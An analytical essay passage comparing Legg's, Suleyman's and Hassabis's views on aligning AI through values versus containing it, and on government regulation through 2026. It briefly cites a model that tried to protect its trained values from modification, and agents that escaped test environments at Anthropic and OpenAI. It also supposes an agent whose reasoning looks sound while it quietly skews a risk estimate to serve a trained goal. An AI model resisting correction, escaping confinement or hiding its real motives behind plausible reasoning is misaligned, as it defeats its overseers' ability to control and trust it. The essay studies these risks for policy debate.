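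Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI agent that manages its stock and is told to prevent shortages. A refrigerated truck breaks down, and a batch of insulin may have become too warm. An agent that acted without deliberating might ship the batch to prevent a shortage. In Legg's loop, the agent would first list its options: ship the insulin, throw it away, or hold it back, tell the pharmacist in charge and look for other supplies. Its world model would then predict that spoiled insulin could put patients in the hospital, that throwing the batch away could leave others without any, and that holding it would cause a delay of a few hours. Next, the agent would judge these results by the values its makers had specified, for example that it must not endanger patients or hide problems from its managers. It would hold the batch and report it, and a person could check each step of its reasoning.

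Patel objected that people who worry about alignment expect an AI to understand the effects of its actions but fear it will care about the wrong ones. He asked what would make a model follow the ethics its makers chose, since a model that has read Mao's books understands Maoist ethics too. Legg answered that the makers have to specify the principles and then check that the system follows them at least as consistently as a group of human experts would. He agreed that rewarding a model whenever it seems ethical could teach it to deceive. He preferred to check its reasoning, question it at length before release and have people watch its decisions afterward. He also saw promise in Deliberative Dialogue, a DeepMind project in which people, with help from AI, judge the result of a kind of debate about what an AI should do.

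The insulin example shows how much depends on those checks. Suppose training had led the agent to give most weight to its shortage figures. It could still write a faultless ethical analysis but put the chance of spoilage at 1% instead of 30%, which would lead it to recommend shipping. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would find nothing wrong. It is hard to dispute that Legg's three properties are necessary, but a system could have all of them and still not act on the values it was supposed to follow. Legg relies on the loop to prevent this, but the model running the loop may not be guided by those values.

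Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised similar problems in *Shane Legg interview on alignment*. One dismissed a better world model and the ability to reflect as mere capability improvements. Another feared that Legg's approach would make models more inclined to pursue results, when much of the case for optimism was that language models did not. A third replied that a model can also deliberate about whether an action breaks a rule. The original poster was more favorable, finding the plan more concrete than anything from OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Shane Legg's necessary properties for every AGI safety plan*, a critic of the later talk objected that labs were already building such systems and that aligned AI of roughly human level "doesn't provide a victory condition", because somebody could still build a more capable system or one without the ethics.

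Legg also told Patel that a consistently ethical system would keep its values, because it would not take actions that undermined them. In December 2025 Wiblin interviewed Rohin Shah, the head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, about evidence including an Anthropic experiment in which a model tried to protect its trained values from modification. The result fits Legg's argument, but a system with bad values might protect them just as hard. Shah expects problems to become visible early enough for researchers to work on them.

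Legg was right that developers would make models reason before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 do so, and the company's "deliberative alignment" trains models to reason about written safety rules. *System 2 Alignment*, a forum post that takes its name from Legg's idea, argues that developers will add deliberation and review anyway because they make agents more useful, so the added safety takes almost no extra effort. Reviewers now have far more reasoning to read than in 2023, but they still need to know whether that reasoning drives the model's actions.

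### Two meanings of containment

Legg and Suleyman meant different things by containment in 2023. Legg, who seems to have rejected it, meant confining a single capable system. Suleyman, who wrote a book calling for it, meant society's power over a technology, including who can get it and whether anyone can shut it down. A company that locked one AI in a sealed room while thousands of copies circulated outside would have confined a system without containing the technology. Legg could accept most of the ten steps in Suleyman's book, and he told Patel that Google DeepMind was already testing for dangerous capabilities and working on governance.

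Legg and Suleyman differed on what should protect people if something goes wrong. Legg thought a very capable system's safety had to come from its own values, while Suleyman wanted people to keep the power to stop it whatever its values were. Legg's plan does little about misuse, because if thieves steal an aligned model or its maker publishes it, someone may be able to train the ethics out.

Suleyman worried more about that kind of spread than about a model's goals, and in 2023 he was fairly optimistic about alignment. He told Wiblin that models become easier to align as they grow, and recalled that people had once expected them always to be racist and toxic. This is good evidence about whether a chatbot will be offensive, but weak evidence about how a system with its own goals would behave.

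Google DeepMind now plans to limit its AI systems as well as align them. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) set out the company's technical approach to AGI safety. Against misuse, they propose tight security, restricted access and monitoring. Against misalignment, they propose training models well, and also monitoring and restricting them in case the training fails. Legg is one of many authors, so the paper is not a personal statement, but the plan he co-wrote includes, as a second line of defense, limits of the kind he had doubted.

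Suleyman has changed more. In 2023 he told Wiblin that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence. He now runs Microsoft AI, which has a team trying to build one. His *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) proposed systems that would be superintelligent only in particular domains and remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity". In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* he wrote that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", and that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee its safety.

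By January 2026 Suleyman had put containment ahead of alignment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X, according to the news report *Microsoft AI CEO*. He used "containment" to mean limiting what an AI system can do, which is close to what Legg had in mind in 2023. Their disagreement began partly as a difference in vocabulary, but it has become a real one about whether to rely first on limits or on values.

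The agents that got out of test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI are some evidence for Legg's doubt that anyone can confine a very capable system. They also give some support to Suleyman's reluctance to trust alignment alone, because a well-aligned agent would presumably have stayed where it was.

His proposal to build narrower systems partly avoids the problem, because an AI that can only do medical work has fewer ways to cause trouble elsewhere. But rivals are building general systems, and Suleyman expects competition at the frontier to cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over the next decade. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* reports doubts that safety pledges can withstand such commercial pressure, and his own book's argument about incentives is a good reason to share them.

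## What they wanted governments to do

In 2023, Hassabis and Suleyman wanted governments to set rules for AI development, not to stop it. Suleyman described the rules he wanted in much more detail than Hassabis did. Legg said little about governments.

### Whether to pause

Hassabis objected fiercely to the six-month halt that the March 2023 pause letter had asked for. He told Mallaby that only the signers would have stopped, that a pause had to cover the whole world, including China, and that nobody would have monitored the halt. He also thought a pause could do harm. He imagined that if chips and data centers kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, a gifted young programmer in his parents' garage would end up owning a computer as powerful as a data center, and the world would depend on "random actors". In 2023, by contrast, there were only a few leading companies, and their heads all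 knew one another.

The first objection is a good one against a voluntary pause. But the letter also called for the pause to be verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause. Nobody had a way to verify a pause, so Hassabis was probably right that it would have depended on trust. Still, a pause that depends on trust is easiest to arrange among a few people who know one another, which is how he described the industry.

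Hassabis's argument about chips depends on replacing the letter's six-month pause with one of ten years. Suleyman told Wiblin that each generation of chips gives roughly two to three times as much computing per dollar. If a generation takes two years, computing per dollar rises by only 19% to 32% in six months, which would hardly change who can build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). In ten years it would multiply by between 32 and 243. Inflection expected to be running 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by December 2023. A decade later, the same computing power would cost as much as 90 to 690 of those chips did in 2023. That is still too expensive for someone working in a garage, but many small companies could afford it. Hassabis's argument was therefore fair against a long halt to training that left chipmakers alone, but weak against the six months that the letter proposed.

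Suleyman wanted governments to be able to stop AI later. In a 2023 essay with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, he suggested that AI had been too powerful to pause that March but that governments would need to be able to halt and steer it in the coming years, according to One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox*. In November, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he said of a pause, "I don't rule it out." He thought the world would have to consider one very seriously within the next five years or so.

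In September 2023, Suleyman said that AI companies would be "welcoming government in" once their models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*. He expected Inflection to have such models within 18 months, so governments would need to be ready by about March 2025.

### Hassabis's three models

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI. In *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, Milmo (2023) reported that Hassabis wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to a longer extract in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he would eventually add an equivalent of CERN for AI safety, and maybe "one day" one of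 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The IPCC's scientists assess published research rather than conducting their own, and governments approve the summary, so negotiators can start from findings they have all accepted. An AI version would give governments a shared account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries pay together for machines that few could afford alone, and an AI version would let them fund safety research in the same way. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and an AI version would audit AI systems or the labs that build them. Hassabis put the IAEA model last, although it is the only one of the three that could detect violations.

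He said that none of these analogies was "directly applicable" to AI, though existing institutions held "valuable lessons". Suleyman explained the weakness of the nuclear analogy that month at The Economic Club of New York (2023). The knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is widely available, he said, but the facilities are expensive and easy to observe, uranium-235 is scarce, and the two bombs dropped on Japan created a taboo. AI keeps getting cheaper, and by 2023 it had caused no comparable disaster. Inspectors would also find a model harder to account for than uranium, because anyone who has its files can copy them. The climate analogy is weak on timing, because a full IPCC assessment takes about six years and Hassabis thought AGI might come within ten.

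Suleyman also wanted to borrow from climate policy. In October 2023 he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They wanted a panel of independent experts to inform governments about what AI could do and what was coming. Suleyman's own experience suggests that such a panel may achieve little. He had been a negotiator at the 2009 climate talks in Copenhagen, which failed to reach consensus even though the IPCC was already two decades old. The failure frustrated him so much that he decided, "We need to invent our way out of this problem." The next year he helped found DeepMind.

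### Suleyman's licenses and laws

Suleyman also wanted national laws. He told Axios that governments should license powerful AI systems, citing aviation, whose safety he credited to "an extremely strict licensing regime". He suggested that the thinking behind controls on technology exports to China could also be applied at home to limit who develops the most powerful AI. He would rather governments acted too early and slowed some innovation than acted too late.

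He dismissed the fear that nobody could regulate AI as "just nonsense", according to Fortune (2023), because governments could reuse frameworks that had worked before. He argued that airlines had needed safety rules to win passengers' trust. That reasoning applies to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since its users may leave, but much less well to misuse, where the customer may be the attacker and the victims are strangers. By October he sounded less sure, telling the Economic Club that "we have never contained something with these characteristics".

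When Wiblin asked which rules should bind AI companies by law, Suleyman first proposed audits of scale, so that outsiders would know the size of each company's latest model. He also wanted to stop models from helping people without specialist knowledge build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Finally, he wanted to keep AI out of elections, and said users should not be able to ask Pi whom it would vote for, or even how two candidates differ.

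The rule on size is the easiest to enforce. Inflection already disclosed how many chips it had, and Suleyman wanted Google DeepMind to declare how much computation it used to train Gemini. But size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suleyman pointed out that developers were by then getting abilities like those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, from models with about 2 billion. The rule on weapons addresses the danger directly but requires good tests. The election rule would deprive voters of some useful information, which Suleyman accepted, and people could still campaign with open models that were already public.

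He told the Economic Club that the law should also make companies spend 20% of their research budgets on safety, and that someone should audit the spending. This rule would be hard to enforce, since a company could count much of its ordinary work on making a model follow instructions as safety work.

Suleyman was unsure who should do the auditing. Academics might learn a lab's secrets and then take a job with a competitor. He preferred commercial security testers, an idea he had discussed with Jen Easterly, the head of the US cybersecurity agency. Such testers have a business reason to keep secrets but can still say publicly whether a company meets a standard. If the labs pay them, though, they also have a business reason to be lenient.

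At Bletchley, Suleyman told journalists that regulators should "focus on the big guys" first, and called open source "a real conundrum", according to City AM's *Entrepreneur says 'focus on the big guys' at AI safety summit*. He told Wiblin that Llama 2, the open-weight model Meta released in 2023, had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe and that he was glad it was available. He worried about models 100 to 10,000 times larger, which could give individuals the powers of a state. He had once placed this danger 20 years away, but he also expected developers to train models 1,000 times larger within three years and open-weight models to follow two to three years behind, which would mean the danger began by about 2029.

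He had no method for limiting such models, and he agreed with a critic who compared the task to stopping rain by catching it in your hands. He admitted his conflict of interest and hoped that other people would make the same case. The conflict is a reason to check his argument but does not refute it. Wiblin, who does not run an AI company, thought he was right.

Suleyman put his faith in law largely because his own efforts inside Google had failed. DeepMind's founders had made an ethics and safety board a condition of the 2014 sale. Suleyman recalled that a later, public board lost three members during a campaign against another member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and that she then left too. He had also wanted DeepMind to become a "global interest company", with a safety mission for AGI in its charter and the freedom to spend much of its income on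 scientific and social goals, but it became an ordinary part of Google. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said of outside oversight.

Suleyman now thought that nation-states should deal with most of the threats he had described. A law has a clear advantage over an ethics board because a company cannot drop it when it becomes embarrassing. But the board broke up over whose values should count, and a regulator would face the same dispute. Suleyman's answer was that people must learn to talk to those they fundamentally disagree with, including China and the Taliban.

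### Legg on safety thresholds

Patel asked Legg whether there should be a framework that specifies the safety measures developers must have once AI reaches certain capabilities, and makes them pause or slow down if they lack those measures. Legg thought this sensible but "quite a hard thing to do". Anthropic had published something similar, and Google DeepMind was thinking about the idea. Setting a capability threshold requires a test for a dangerous ability and a safeguard strong enough to deal with it, ideally before any system has the ability. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

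Legg did not tell Patel whether governments should enforce such thresholds. He called the choice of which ethics an AGI should follow "a problem for society and ethicists", but did not explain how society would settle it.

### The charge of self-interest

On the Sunday before the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun accused Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "massive corporate lobbying". He thought the rules they wanted would regulate open-source AI "out of existence" and leave a few companies in control, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. Hassabis denied that his company wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they should restrain. He said the risks included near-term harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors and, in the longer term, the possibility that people could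 not control AGI. He did not want to wait until "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening" to start discussing regulation. He also wanted China in the discussion, consistent with his objection to a pause that excluded it.

This is a good argument for starting early, but LeCun's complaint was about who would benefit. Hassabis's three models are fairly easy to defend on that point, since a scientific panel would cost a start-up nothing and inspectors would presumably visit Google before most of its rivals. Suleyman's proposals are harder to defend. Licenses favor companies that can afford lawyers and auditors, and limits on open-weight models would remove free alternatives to what Inflection sold. In his favor, he wanted to begin with the largest companies, which would spare smaller ones at least until they grew. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake, because it was giving its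 models away and stood to lose from such limits.

### What governments did

The governments at Bletchley backed a scientific report on the risks of AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, little more than a year later. It is close to the first step Hassabis proposed, and was produced much faster than the IPCC's reports. For safety testing, governments mostly set up national bodies instead of a shared laboratory like CERN. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other countries followed. These institutes have tested important models, but at first they had to rely on companies to give them access voluntarily.

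Suleyman told the Economic Club to expect an executive order within a month or two. President Biden signed one at the end of October 2023. It included the kind of rule on size that Suleyman wanted, requiring developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since August 2026 has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported. The rules are binding, as Suleyman wanted, but they do not require developers to get a license before releasing a model.

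Countries made less progress together. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety that critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis said there that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. "Just look at climate," he said. He had proposed the climate panel as a starting point 16 months earlier.

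In June 2026 a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Suleyman had suggested in 2023 that the logic of export controls could apply to domestic developers. Anthropic had no established rules to follow, unlike an aircraft maker, which knows in advance what it must prove to get a license.

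### What Hassabis and Suleyman ask for now

Hassabis called this episode "a bit of a wake-up call". In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. The body would choose benchmarks that define a frontier model. Developers would hand over any such model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, for deception and for attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that labs could not tune their models to pass. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment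 in the United States. He told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

In 2023 he had said audits should happen "one day", and now he wanted them within months. He had also become more open to slowing down, because the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. This would address his earlier objection that nobody would monitor a pause, and it might also protect the labs from competition law, which can treat an agreement among rivals to hold back as collusion. He wrote that people could manage the technical risks only if they gave themselves enough time, and added, "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that."

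His complaint about China still applies, because an American test cannot stop a Chinese lab from building a model in China or publishing one that anyone can download. Hassabis himself told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models within 18 months, beyond the control of any government. A test before release also comes too late to prevent accidents inside a lab, such as the agents' escapes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

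LeCun's old charge fits this plan better than the 2023 plan, because the industry would provide most of the money and help design the first tests. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the proposal as an improvement but warned of regulatory capture and argued that the body would need a government regulator above it: "You need an SEC to your FINRA." Hassabis did call for federal oversight, and he would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. Amodei prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models, which is close to what Suleyman wanted in 2023.

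In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Elon Musk and Altman backed him (Ingham, 2026, *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*). Technology stocks came under pressure the next day (Digital Journal, 2026, *French defence group Thales calls on governments to regulate AI*). A week later Gao (2026, *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*) reported Suleyman's view that people should not automatically regard regulation as bad and that companies should not create things they cannot control. A government that enforced the second part would have to stop any lab that could not show it was in control, which could include Suleyman's own superintelligence team at Microsoft, even though his statement sounds milder than his call for licenses.
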